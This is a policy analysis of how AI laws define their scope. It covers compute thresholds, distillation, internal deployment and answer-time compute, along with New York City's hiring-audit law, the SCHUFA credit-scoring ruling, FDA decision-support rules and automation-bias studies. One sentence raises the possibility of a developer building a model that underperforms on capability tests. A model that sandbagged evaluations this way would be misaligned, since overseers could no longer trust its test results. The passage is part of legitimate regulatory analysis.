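A firm may also train its model on the outputs of another company's stronger model, a technique called distillation. Suppose it uses 8 × 10^24 operations, which would cost about $7 million at the same price. That is far below the American threshold. The states count compute that a developer uses to modify an existing model, but this firm trains a new one. Whether a firm is a frontier developer also depends on the compute that it has itself used or intends to use. Companies that only build on others' models are not frontier developers in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and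 Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The first version of New York's law counted a distilled model as a frontier model if its source was one and the distillation cost more than $5 million, so the $7 million model would have qualified. But the duties applied only to a "large developer", one that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The distiller, having spent $7 million, would have had no duties. The distillation provision would mostly have covered compact models from companies that were already large. The amendments removed it, but keeping it would not have extended the duties to a newcomer.

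In the EU, the presumption would cover the distiller only if the compute used for the other company's model counted towards the distiller's total. Otherwise, the firm should notify the Commission if its model matches the best available, and the Commission can designate a less capable model once it learns that the model exists. The distiller is the hardest case for all these laws, because training compute is a poor measure of what a model has learned from a stronger one.

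Some companies also fall between the European and American thresholds or close to them. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, classed France and Canada as boundary cases. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both train general-purpose models, but outside estimates put their models below 10^26 operations as of July 2026. If those estimates are right, neither company is a frontier developer under the state laws, whatever its revenue. The study covers the EU and other economies without a frontier developer, and found that none of those outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. European law may therefore be the only law requiring evaluation of a model below the American threshold, apart from rules in the United States and China, which the study does not cover.

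### What applies to a model below the line

In the EU, providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk must still meet the ordinary duties in the table. These duties mainly help customers and copyright holders understand the model, and they do not require providers to test for dangerous capabilities.

The Act also has rules that depend on how AI is used, regardless of compute. It bans some practices, and since August 2026 Article 50 has imposed transparency requirements on certain systems. Its rules for high-risk systems cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so a company that builds a recruitment tool on the distiller's model would have duties under them. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, and according to The National Law Review they will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, the use of a model trained with just under 10^25 operations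 is less regulated than the Act originally provided for.

China's main rules for generative AI have no compute threshold. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that providers of public-facing services able to influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. All three test developers could be covered. However, the assessments mainly concern content and ordinary security, so covered models may not be checked for catastrophic risks. The paper recommends adding such checks.

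General law also applies, and California's and New York's statutes expressly leave duties under other laws in place. An injured person can sue a developer for negligence or a defective product, although courts have little experience treating a model's output as a product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly covers software. Consumer law prohibits deceptive claims, so a developer that advertises a safety test it never ran faces legal risk regardless of how much compute it uses.

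These laws work best for harms that are common and that companies can afford to pay for, but the frontier laws are concerned with catastrophes. California defines catastrophic risk as starting at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A start-up with $20 million in revenue could not pay damages on that scale, so the threat of a judgment gives it much less reason to be careful than it would give a rich firm, and its victims might get very little. Regulators could learn from a series of Level 2 car crashes and order a fix, but a law meant to prevent catastrophes has to work before the first one.

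California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but they acknowledged in the text of SB 53 that such companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that new legislation might then be necessary. The state has no power to designate a model in the meantime. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold itself through secondary legislation.

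### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also avoid many of the duties for a model above the threshold if it never releases the model. Companies often give their own staff versions of a model with fewer safeguards than the public version has. These internal versions may also be able to edit company code or start training runs. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the EU AI Act, the Californian and New York laws, and a 2025 federal bill handle internal use.

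Under the state laws, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so the public report on a new model is not due while only employees use it. Large frontier developers must also describe how they review risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". Kwon and Casper reported in January 2026 that neither state defines the phrase. It could refer to how many hours staff use the model, how many systems it can reach, or how far the company relies on its work. Illinois adopted the same phrase six months later, also without a definition.

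The missing definition of "extensive" use has a limited effect because the term appears in only one item on the list of things a safety framework must describe. Another item requires the company to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of any kind, and the company must send regulators summaries, normally every three months, whether or not that use is "extensive". The more serious weakness is that the summaries cover "any assessment" of internal risk, and the company largely decides when to assess. A smaller frontier developer, like the start-up, does not have to send summaries.

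Frequent changes to a system make this harder. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then changes daily through February, training it further and giving it access to more tools. By March it may be able to do much more, although no single change met the company's own definition of a substantial modification. The regulator would receive the next summary without the underlying test data.

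EU law is stronger on models used inside a company, but partly untested. The AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and its preamble treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into such a system. Kwon and Casper conclude that most models in operational use inside a company would probably qualify. But they note that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which most of the relevant companies have signed, ties detailed reports on a model to its market release. For a model used only internally, officials would mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures.

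The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, has a wider gap. It would define covered developers broadly and let officials ask them for their code, training data and model weights. But its ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only when the model leaves the developer's custody. Before then, officials would have to know which company to ask, and they would have little reason to ask about a system that no outsider uses.

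Officials will learn from New York's register who the large frontier developers are, but not what they run internally. Illinois's audits should reveal more, because the auditor can see unredacted documents and must report on whether the company has met its duties, including those on internal use. The audits do not start until 2028.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Developers' internal use of their models is a reason to define a law's scope by developer rather than by model. An employee's coding assistant may combine several models, and its developer may retrain them every week. It is hard to establish which of these is "the model" and whether its training compute has passed 10^26 operations, and much easier to identify the developer. Many important precautions are also company-wide decisions, such as how to protect models from theft, who can overrule a release, and whether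 staff can report a danger.

The American laws are already partly company-based. They make the company responsible for the safety framework and set a $500 million threshold for its revenue. But revenue matters only once the company has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. A fully company-based law would drop the compute condition and apply, for example, to any company spending more than $500 million a year on developing AI.

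Such a law would probably cover the rich firm despite its smaller model. It would also make distillation less useful to large companies for avoiding regulation, because the duties would apply however they trained their models. If the law counted affiliates together, as the state laws do for revenue, the firm could not easily avoid it by moving the work to a subsidiary.

A $500 million spending test would exclude both the start-up and the distiller, since neither spends anything close to that. The start-up would even lose the light duties it has now. Spending is a poor measure of capability because a company can buy or copy a capability cheaply once another company has paid to create it. The test would also cover companies it shouldn't. A carmaker, for example, could spend $500 million on driving software without training anything that would help with a biological weapon. To exclude the carmaker,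 legislators would need to specify which kinds of AI count, which would again require them to define models.

Spending is also harder to check than revenue. An auditor can confirm a company's total sales from its accounts, but people can disagree about how much of an engineer's salary or a shared data centre counts as "developing AI". California's annual review must consider whether a company can tell in advance that a definition covers it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Revenue satisfies both criteria well, which may explain why three states chose it even though it is a worse measure of danger than compute.

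A law could use both a company test and a model test, and cover any developer that meets either one. It would then cover the rich firm because of its spending and the start-up because of its compute. It would still not cover the distiller unless an official had the power to designate the distiller's model.

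## How capable models end up below a compute threshold

The first test in all four frontier laws is the number of operations a developer used in training. In 2023, when President Biden's executive order set the American threshold at 10^26 operations, the most capable language models were also the ones trained with the most operations. Developers have since found several ways to get more capability from each operation, and some of these methods add nothing to the count.

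### Why regulators chose training compute

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge quantity of text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers increase compute together with model size and training data, a relationship researchers call a scaling law. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reproduces a plot of 231 language models in which larger training runs reach lower loss. A regulator who knows how much compute a company plans to use can therefore predict, before training starts, roughly how low the loss will be.

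But regulators care about danger, not loss. Heim and Koessler note that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but that none of these correlations is perfect. The link between loss and capability is especially uneven. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, reports that small versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, scored close to zero on arithmetic, and that performance jumped once training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Even so, all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, since code written to break into a computer either works or doesn't.

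The thresholds were also meant to cover few companies. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. For more than a year after the order, every frontier model was below the American threshold of 10^26. The first model above it in the records of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 operations.

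### Working out the number

For many language models, the developer can estimate training compute from two figures: the number of parameters, P, and the number of tokens the model trains on, D. The European Commission (2025) gives the formula in its guidelines for model providers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to correct the parameters takes about twice as many, or four.

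Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is under the EU's threshold. Training one with 405 billion parameters on the same text takes 3.6 × 10^25, which is over the EU's threshold but well under the American one. Meta released models of these two sizes in 2024. Erben and colleagues estimate about 3.8 × 10^25 for the larger, Llama 3 405B.

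| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model (Commission's example) | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | No |
| Smaller model, more text (Commission's example) | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | No |
| 70 billion parameters | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 405 billion parameters | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
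| Mixture of experts, 1 trillion parameters (invented) | 40 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | No |

A model's size is a poor guide to its training compute. The Commission's smaller model used more compute than the one six times its size because it was trained on eleven times as much text. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the ratio of training data to active parameters had grown 3.1 times a year since 2022 in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

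In the last row, P counts only the parameters active on each token, because the model is a mixture of experts. In such a model, a small component called a router sends each token to a few of the many sub-networks, or "experts", and the rest do no arithmetic on that token. If all trillion parameters worked on every token, training would take 9 × 10^25 operations, 25 times as many as it does with only the active ones.

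In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led a research lab at the model developer Cohere, treated it as unsettled whether regulators should count the compute for every expert in a mixture-of-experts model or only for those active when the model answers. She recommended counting all of it. The formula already does this, because each expert trains on the tokens it receives and the sum over all tokens includes every expert's work. But the full model can store more than 40 billion parameters' worth of knowledge, so it may be considerably more capable than an ordinary model with the same compute.

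These figures are approximate. A developer may also estimate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of processors, the hours they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so a company that acceptably reports 9 × 10^24 operations could have used 1.17 × 10^25. Such estimates are too imprecise to distinguish the two companies at 1.01 and 0.99 × 10^25, although their legal positions differ greatly.

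### Better recipes

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations, through cleaner data, better model designs and better training methods. Research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* estimated that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. The estimate predates 2025, and the rate may have changed. At that rate, performance that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about two and a half years. GPT-4's level, reached with about 2 × 10^25 operations in 2022, would take about 5 × 10^23 by the end of 2026, a twentieth of the EU's threshold.

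Hooker's evidence for this trend came from a public leaderboard of open models. The best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. Hooker compares models by size, but the legal thresholds are measured in operations. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on about 3.5 trillion, so by the formula Falcon used only about five times as much compute.

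Much of the work that makes training more efficient uses a lot of compute, and the laws don't count that compute toward their thresholds. The Commission tells developers not to count exploratory research that teaches their staff to train more efficiently. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that developers use most of their research compute on work other than the final run.

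Models below a fixed threshold will therefore become more capable over time. They will not necessarily become more dangerous, because people build defences against abilities that have been around for a while. Erben and colleagues think the EU's threshold already covers earlier models that probably pose no systemic risk, and they recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

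A model first learns to predict text in a long stage called pre-training. Developers then teach it to follow instructions and, increasingly, to reason. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators not count compute used after pre-training toward thresholds, partly because it usually equaled about 1% of pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. The developer of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, used about 20% of the model's compute on training after pre-training. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, wrote that they would probably not have anticipated this a year earlier. They also noted that this later training produced disproportionately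 large gains in structured reasoning.

The EU and the American states do count this compute. A developer that spent 9 × 10^24 operations on pre-training and a fifth of its total compute on later stages would therefore reach 1.1 × 10^25 operations and cross the EU's threshold. Outsiders will often struggle to check such a total. Erben and colleagues found that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had published detailed information about how it divided its compute.

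The formula can also leave out most of the compute. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that learned by playing itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move in its practice games and only about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would leave out more than 99% of the compute. The imbalance is smaller in a language model, but writing a token still takes about two operations per parameter. If a model writes ten answers and trains on one of them, it uses about 26 operations per parameter for each token it trains on, instead of the 6 needed for training alone. When the resulting data is not public, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all the answers, including discarded ones.

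### Computation at answer time

A trained model can also do better by working longer on each question. It may write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. If it succeeds on 5% of attempts at a task and the attempts are independent, a user who can recognise a success has a 92% chance of getting at least one in fifty attempts.

A model can become much more capable after training without any change to its training compute count. Heim and Koessler report that improvements made after pre-training, including better ways of prompting a model, can raise its capabilities as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Hooker points out that users can also paste whole books into some models, so a model may use specialised biological material that its training never included.

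*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI after training, notes that the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code do not address the compute a model uses to answer. The laws in California, New York and Illinois likewise count only the compute used to train and modify a model. Ansari suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 when it can sample and reason at length. Those figures are illustrative, not measured, but the trend is real. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times.

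A developer pays to train a model once, and everyone who uses it benefits. Answer-time compute must be paid for again by each user on each task, and fifty attempts cost fifty times as much as one. The same model is therefore more dangerous when used by a well-funded group than by an amateur, and a figure fixed at training cannot reflect that difference.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model, can also greatly reduce training compute. The student needs fewer examples because the teacher's answers are cleaner than ordinary web text and often include worked reasoning.

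A little extra training can greatly improve a model's narrow skills. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Erben and colleagues describe an experiment in which extra training on high-quality synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of its original training compute. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63%. However, the small models seemed to lack the larger ones' ability to reason across different subjects, so a good mathematics score was weak evidence of general ability.

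The company that distilled a model with 8 × 10^24 operations fell below the EU's threshold because the Commission's guidelines do not count the teacher's own training. The distiller must still count the compute used to generate the teacher's answers if the data is not public. If the teacher uses 400 billion parameters per token and writes a trillion tokens, this adds 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 operations, for a total of 8.8 × 10^24. A distiller that buys the answers from another company may not know the teacher's size and would have to guess.

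Excluding the teacher's training compute is defensible. If the Commission counted it, a tiny model that sorts customer emails would exceed the threshold whenever its developer had trained it on a frontier model's answers. But the exclusion also leaves out the training that a distilled model's abilities came from.

A developer could also use any of these techniques to stay below a threshold on purpose, though for most developers the reason to use them is to save money.

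### Narrow biological models

Models that predict protein structures or generate genetic sequences need far less compute than general-purpose models, by a factor of about 100 according to Heim and Koessler. Biden's order therefore set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data.

According to Hooker, by mid-2024 one protein model, xTrimoPGLM, had exceeded this threshold by a factor of about six, and many others were within a factor of ten of it. None of these models seemed clearly more dangerous than its predecessors. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether such a threshold made sense, because researchers had not established scaling laws for specialised biological tools and many laboratories could afford to cross it.

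The order has been revoked, and the frontier laws have no biological threshold. They also apply only to general-purpose or broadly trained models, so a specialised protein model would probably fall outside them however much compute its developer used, even if the general threshold were lowered.

### Whether dangerous models sit below the line

Whether models below the line can be as dangerous as those above it depends on the harm.

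Models below a compute threshold can plainly cause everyday harms. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which defends the thresholds, concedes that they are poorly suited to problems such as sexual images made without the subject's consent. The Commission's examples include an image generator that took about 10^23 operations to train, a hundredth of the EU's threshold. Hooker adds that larger models produce more toxic text and are more likely to leak personal data from their training, and that both effects appear far below 10^25 operations. These harms are widespread, but the frontier laws are not meant to address them. Rules about particular uses, and laws on privacy and abuse, can cover them without a compute threshold.

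Models just behind the frontier are the natural ones to examine for catastrophic risk. In April 2026 the best open-weight models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, scored 54 on the general index in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), against 60 for the leading closed model, GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months since January. Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3, in July. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Companies tend to choose benchmarks that flatter their models, but K3 was clearly not far behind.

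Whether K3 is below a threshold is harder to say, because its training compute depends on how many of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active for each token. If Moonshot trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the most in any of the Commission's examples, pre-training would need about one parameter in six to be active to cross the American threshold, and about one in sixty to cross the EU's. Mixture-of-experts models commonly activate a few per cent. If K3 activated 5%, its pre-training would have used about 3 × 10^25 operations, which is between the two thresholds. More text or a great deal of reinforcement learning could push the total over the American threshold too. This rough estimate suggests that a model close to the frontier in mid-2026 could have stayed below 10^26.

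An index score measures general ability, which is only indirect evidence of the abilities that worry legislators, such as breaking into a hospital's network or guiding somebody through growing a pathogen. Testing for those abilities requires specialist tasks. With open-weight models, testers also need to remove the safeguards first, because users can do the same by training the model further.

Cyber ability may also be more likely than biological ability to appear in models with modest compute. An attacker can often check immediately whether hacking code works, so repeated attempts can make up for a weaker model. Checking biological instructions usually requires slow, skilled laboratory work, so repeated attempts with a weak model are much less useful.

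Neither Newsom nor Hooker pointed to a model below a threshold that had helped anyone cause harm on the scale these laws address. The case for covering Level 2 cars started with deaths in identified crashes, whereas the case for covering smaller AI models rests on their performance in tests, most of which measure general ability. Legislators trying to prevent a first catastrophe can reasonably act on test results, but these are weaker evidence and support cheap precautions better than expensive ones.

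### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

Hooker concluded that the thresholds were shortsighted and would probably do little to reduce risk. She argued that nobody had justified 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number, that researchers were bad at predicting which abilities would appear at which scale, and that policymakers had not said how to count operations. She also argued that risk depends on the whole system a model works in, including its tools and the other models it calls, and that counting one model's operations ignores the rest. She warned that a uniform threshold would be over-inclusive because it penalises models that serve many languages, which need more compute to do equally well in each.

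Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had paid too little attention to the purpose of the thresholds. They argued that compute, as an initial filter, only has to identify the models that deserve testing, so a crude proxy is good enough. They also thought that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. They compared this approach with American environmental regulation, in which a contaminant concentration above a set level leads to a fuller risk assessment.

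They also argued that the obvious alternatives would make worse first filters. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists. Proving that a model lacks an ability is difficult, and a company can choose easy tests or build a model that underperforms on them. Transformer added that without a filter, every new model would need testing, which would be very expensive for start-ups and usually unnecessary.

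Two of Hooker's objections are weaker now. She objected that almost no model met the criteria, which risked making the thresholds "decorative", but companies have since exceeded both. The Commission has also issued guidelines that resolve many of her questions about how to count compute, at least in the EU. Her objection about the compute models use when answering is stronger than when she made it. Heim and Koessler gave three reasons for counting only pre-training compute. One was that later training used little compute, which was not true of DeepSeek-R1, released within a year of their paper. The other two, that scaling laws describe pre-training and that developers fine-tune models too often to remeasure each time, do not depend on how much compute later training uses.

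Heim and Koessler's central claim has held up better. The leading models on the April 2026 index came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which have far more compute than most of their rivals. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Developers with less compute have stayed close, but new abilities still tend to appear first in models from the companies with the most, so training compute works as a way of finding the next frontier model.

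A compute threshold works less well for finding the models that catch up a few months later. Erben and colleagues say regulators must choose between learning what is coming and covering every model with a given level of ability. They recommend using compute for the first goal, to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Transformer also limited its defence to the first appearance of a danger and set aside the question of what to do as it spreads.

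Heim and Koessler's second stage does not solve this problem, because it tests only models above the threshold. Testing can release the developer of a harmless model from further duties, but it cannot catch a dangerous model below the threshold. In the table of ten invented models, the second stage could clear G and I, but it would not test B.

The European Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold partly solves this problem, but officials first have to notice the model. One method that Erben and colleagues propose for catching companies that under-report their compute could help. Officials would compare each model's benchmark scores with its declared compute and investigate those that do unusually well. This would also identify unusually efficient or well-distilled models whose developers reported their compute honestly. The comparison would take little work for public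 models, and the Commission could then designate the models it found. Officials in California, New York and Illinois could make the same comparison but would have no power to extend the law's duties to those models.

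## Laws that apply only when software decides without a human

Laws about how software treats individual people, such as job applicants and borrowers, often apply only when the software makes a decision alone or nearly alone. An employer or bank may therefore be able to avoid them by having a person sign off on the result. Similarly, autonomous-vehicle law doesn't cover Level 2 cars because a driver supervises them. Drivers tend to stop checking software that usually works, and office workers may do the same.

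### New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from screening applicants with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race or gives them high scores. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines reach $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use is a separate violation.

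A tool counts only if the employer uses its score or recommendation to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The council left that phrase undefined. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined it in the rules it adopted in 2023. An employer now meets the test only by doing one of these things:

1. relying on the tool's output alone
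2. giving the output more weight than any other criterion
3. using the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgement.

Under the rules, a score that counts for as much as the interview does not substantially assist the decision, although in ordinary English it would. The law covers a tool that gets 34% of the weight when an interview and a written test split the rest equally, but not one that gets 49% when the interview gets 51%, even though the second tool has more influence over who gets the job.

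The department's first draft, in September 2022, had a wider third condition, "overrule or modify". In December it deleted "or modify", saying it wanted a more focused definition. Under the first draft, a recruiter who moved an applicant from "interview" to "maybe" after seeing a low score would have brought the tool within the law. Under the final rules, the score has to overrule a conclusion, so this condition isn't met when a recruiter sees the score before reading the application and hasn't yet reached a conclusion. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the public consultation which found that industry lobbying shaped the definition.

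The rules require an audit of software that rejects applicants before anyone reads their applications, even if a person makes the final choice. They don't require one for software that searches a database of CVs for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied.

### Why a missing audit proves little

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for the required documents (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit.

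Nobody can tell from these numbers how many employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have withheld an audit. The students could also have missed a document on an obscure page or a notice that an employer sends by email. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot distinguish a violation from an exemption. They also point out that two employers using identical software can have different legal duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

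The researchers asked employers to correct any errors, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three said it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, so the law had changed that employer's behaviour without producing an audit.

The law sets no pass mark, but an employer with a bad result has a reason not to publish it, because the audit could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. American regulators commonly treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were that low. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below 80%, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

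Later counts are larger but no easier to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits by November 2024, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report found that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Some of that software doesn't score applicants, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how many companies are breaking the law.

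In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about AI hiring tools never reached the city department responsible for enforcement. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

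According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, all 32 companies had already published audits. The review therefore tested the quality of audits from employers who accepted that the law applied to them, and did not examine employers who had published nothing. The city agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, saying it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, although job applicants can hardly complain about a tool they haven't been told about.

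The city could learn much more by requiring a short declaration from every employer that uses scoring software, including those that consider themselves exempt. The federal crash-reporting order already does something similar for Level 2 cars.

### When a credit score is a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, appears to set a stricter test. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. Read literally, "solely" would let a company avoid these rules by having an employee confirm each outcome.

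The EU's top court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data. The company told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

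The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) recounts that a German court saw that OQ would get no explanation from anyone if SCHUFA was treated as having made no decision. SCHUFA would not owe her one, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, explains that the only part of the test really in dispute was whether a score could be a decision, since SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically and refusing credit plainly affects people. The judges relied on the German court's finding that a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases" (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*).

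The judges read the definition by function. They treated SCHUFA's scoring as the decision because it settled the outcome in practice, so the bank employee's later involvement did not change SCHUFA's duties. Under a formal reading, the employee who refused the loan would have been the decision-maker.

The approach makes the law less predictable. The judgment gives no percentage for "strongly", so a score that one bank follows 98% of the time and another follows 60% of the time might be a decision at the first bank and only information at the second. SCHUFA would have to know how closely its clients follow its scores to know its own duties. OQ also waited more than five years for the judgment after complaining to the regulator. But a written policy is less likely to satisfy a court that examines what lenders do than to satisfy New York's rules, which depend partly on the weights an employer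 says it uses.

### Medical software that a doctor can check

In American law, whether medical software is regulated as a medical device depends partly on whether a human can check its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software that helps clinicians make decisions from the legal definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) device rules do not apply to it. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for this exemption. According to the conditions quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, the software must also work with medical information, support a health professional's decisions, and let that professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

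A program that recommends a drug could be exempt from medical device regulation if it lists the relevant test results and treatment guidelines, but it would be a device if it gave no reasons for the recommendation.

The FDA issued its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency moved its limit on urgent decisions into the condition about independent review because a clinician who must act at once may be unable to check the basis for the software's recommendation. An article in the National Law Review adds that the FDA will consider how automated the software is. The agency has not specified which decisions are "time-critical". It has relaxed another limit and will not enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives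 a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

The FDA can check much of this by looking at whether the product's screen shows the reasons, while New York's department would have to find out how recruiters in each company use a score. But the FDA's exemption depends on whether a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation. Many doctors who can review it may not, or may still miss the mistake when they do.

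### Whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether showing clinicians a model's reasons helps them. In the experiment, 457 American hospital clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and estimated how likely various causes were. Without AI advice, they were right 73% of the time. Advice from a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia because a patient was old, lowered it by 11.3 points.

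Some of the clinicians also saw images highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The biased model still lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points, so the explanations gave little protection. This software would be a medical device anyway because it analyses X-rays, and a highlighted image explains less than a list of guidelines and test results. But the result still weakens the assumption that clinicians will reject bad advice if they can see the basis for it.

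Experience helps people resist wrong suggestions from software, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram and told the radiologists that it came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

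| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

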